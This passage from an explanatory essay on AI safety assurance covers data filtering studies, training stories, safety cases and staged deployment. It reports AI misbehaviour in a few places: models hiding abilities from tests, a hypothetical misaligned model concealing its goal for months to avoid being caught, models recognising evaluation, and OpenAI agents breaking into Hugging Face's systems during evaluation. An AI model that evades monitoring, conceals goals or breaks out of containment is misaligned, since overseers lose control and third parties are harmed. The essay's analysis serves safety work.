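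These are large improvements, but even the best left about a sixth of the harmful answers, so the revised data could still fail to meet a strict tolerance. The method also needs a failure that somebody has already found. Goodfire tried to remove that requirement by grouping random test prompts and training pairs with similar directions. One group showed increased compliance with harmful requests, though Goodfire does not claim that grouping alone would have revealed the role of the formatting instructions.

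Other failures have been much harder to remove. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven habits that appeared afterwards, such as using bold type and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples by several methods, including probes, a language-model judge and a gradient-based estimate. For most habits, removing the top 10 or 25 per cent worked no better than removing examples at random.

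Only about 0.2 per cent of the training examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", but removing the 10 per cent that ranked highest did not make the model say it less. Removing all bold type from the training data did not reduce the share of answers that used it. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the habits. Rosser and Lee suggest that the starting model already associated these habits with being an assistant, and that almost any assistant training brought them out.

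The exception was refusal, which filtering did change. Goodfire's success also concerned refusals, so the two results are more consistent than they first appear. Rosser and Lee's methods also worked when they deliberately mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Misaligned answers fell from 18.7 per cent to 2.7 per cent after filtering with a probe, and to zero after filtering with the judge. *Concept Influence*, by another group, reports similar success. A model trained on the safest 5 per cent of a dataset was as capable as one trained on all of it, and scored much lower for malicious behaviour.

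Filtering therefore seems to work when particular examples teach the failure, but often fails when training brings out a habit the starting model already had. In the second case, the developer may need to change the starting model or add examples that contradict the habit. Rosser and Lee used a small, low-cost version of the usual training, so full-scale training might give different results.

### Training stories

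After several rounds of checks and revisions, someone has to explain why the final version is good enough. Evan Hubinger proposed that developers write a training story, which states what sort of model they want and why training should produce it.

The first half of the story, the training goal, describes how the model should work internally and explains why any model that works that way would be acceptable. The second half, the training rationale, lists the constraints that training imposes, such as fitting all the data, and explains why training should produce the intended model instead of another that meets the same constraints.

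For the coloured shapes, the goal is a classifier that sorts by shape. The constraint of fitting the red squares and blue circles leaves four rules, so the developer has to explain why this learner would pick shape. The format requires the developer to write down that explanation, which is an assumption about inductive bias and may be wrong. In Hubinger's example, a cat classifier learns to use the same visual cues as people, but there is now evidence that image networks often rely on different cues.

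Checks can replace part of this assumption. A developer might inspect models during training and discard any that follow a bad rule. But if the inspection can miss complicated rules, the developer still has to assume that training is unlikely to reach a bad rule complicated enough for the inspection to miss. This is weaker than assuming exactly which solution training will reach, and trial runs could provide some evidence for it.

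### Safety cases

Other industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, use a more formal document called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a report that uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for the setting where it will operate. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to AI systems that might cause a catastrophe, and divides the possible arguments into four kinds. Each kind of argument needs some assumption about what training produces.

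| Argument | Claim | Assumption about training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe | It has not learned to hide abilities from the tests |
| Control | Safeguards would stop it | Any trained monitors also work on unfamiliar misbehaviour |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause a catastrophe but would not | Its good behaviour extends to situations nobody tested |
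| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe | The advisers' own training made their judgement reliable |

Control requires the weakest assumption about the system itself, because it allows that the system may have learned the wrong goal. Trustworthiness requires the strongest assumption, and is the closest of the four to a claim that the specification was adequate.

Anthropic has suggested that a safety case should ideally support an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, though it doubts that anyone could mathematically guarantee safety in the real world. Setting such a limit would require the miss rates and overlaps discussed above. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the alignment community's current approach to safety cases and uses methods from established safety engineering to rework existing sketches, including one about deceptive alignment.

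Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview shows how a real argument can depend on an assumption about inductive bias. The report distinguishes misalignment that would leave signs in the data used after pretraining from misalignment that would not. The second group includes accidental generalisation from examples that each look harmless, for which the report cites the study containing the bird-name experiment. Anthropic accepts that such behaviour is hard to rule out in every situation, but sees no reason to expect it to be strategic or consistent across contexts. It therefore does not expect the behaviour to cause significant harm at current levels of capability.

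That is a claim about which unintended solutions training tends to produce. Part of the evidence for it is that earlier models had shown no signs of dangerous, coherent goals after release. Anthropic gives this track record less weight than before, because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance over its predecessor than previous models had been. Anthropic had also found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment, but those experiments used much less capable models. The report concludes that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models".

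OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity. The initial guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They also recommend tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested and setting thresholds that would block further progress. This would help with a common reason why different checks miss the same problem, but it depends on measuring recognition that a model does not mention.

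### Narrowing the claim

A developer who can't show that a model is adequate for every use can instead claim that it is adequate for fewer uses. Adequacy depends on the deployment distribution, so limiting the system to the kinds of input the checks covered can make the same model adequate.

For example, suppose a model errs on 0.1 per cent of familiar inputs and 5 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and a fifth of all requests are unfamiliar. Its overall error rate is about 1.1 per cent. A filter that refuses 95 per cent of unfamiliar inputs and 2 per cent of familiar ones reduces the error rate on the remaining requests to about 0.16 per cent, but it refuses about a fifth of all requests. The filter also needs checking, because a trained filter may fail on inputs unlike its training data, as Fomin's classifiers did.

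Limits on who may use a system and what it may do also make a claim about its safety easier to support. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a small set of customers, so its risk report did not consider dangers that depend on external use. Anthropic would need further evidence before a general release. Inside the company, people used the model heavily as an autonomous agent, and it could perform most of the actions the report covered. Limited access alone therefore could not rule out any of the dangers the report covered.

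Developers can widen the claim gradually by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, with a safety review before each advance: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and external deployment. During research, when there is least evidence about a model's alignment, OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains access to more people and systems, safety depends more on the model's own behaviour.

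Each stage provides data that no earlier test could, because real users choose the inputs. Better monitoring detects a problem after fewer failures. If the monitoring has a one-in-four chance of catching each failure, independently of the others, an average of four will have happened by the time it catches the first, whether failures are common or rare. If one use in 10,000 fails, the first detection will take about 40,000 uses on average.

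A developer can accept four poor film recommendations in order to find a fault, but can't test a system this way if a single action could cause a catastrophe. When failures are mild and reversible, the developer can leave part of the question until after release and keep measuring. Before release, the developer still has to show that the remaining failures would be mild and that somebody would notice them.

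An inadequate model can also get through a stage without any warning. For example, employees may never make the requests that the public will make. Anthropic's report considers a misaligned model that avoids any detectable misbehaviour for many months, even after public release, because it can't risk being caught. Anthropic thinks this very unlikely for its earlier models, since they couldn't conceal a goal so reliably, but the argument weakens as models improve.

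A model can also reach the outside world before it is deployed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while the agents were still being evaluated. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, and it now trains its frontier models without live internet access.
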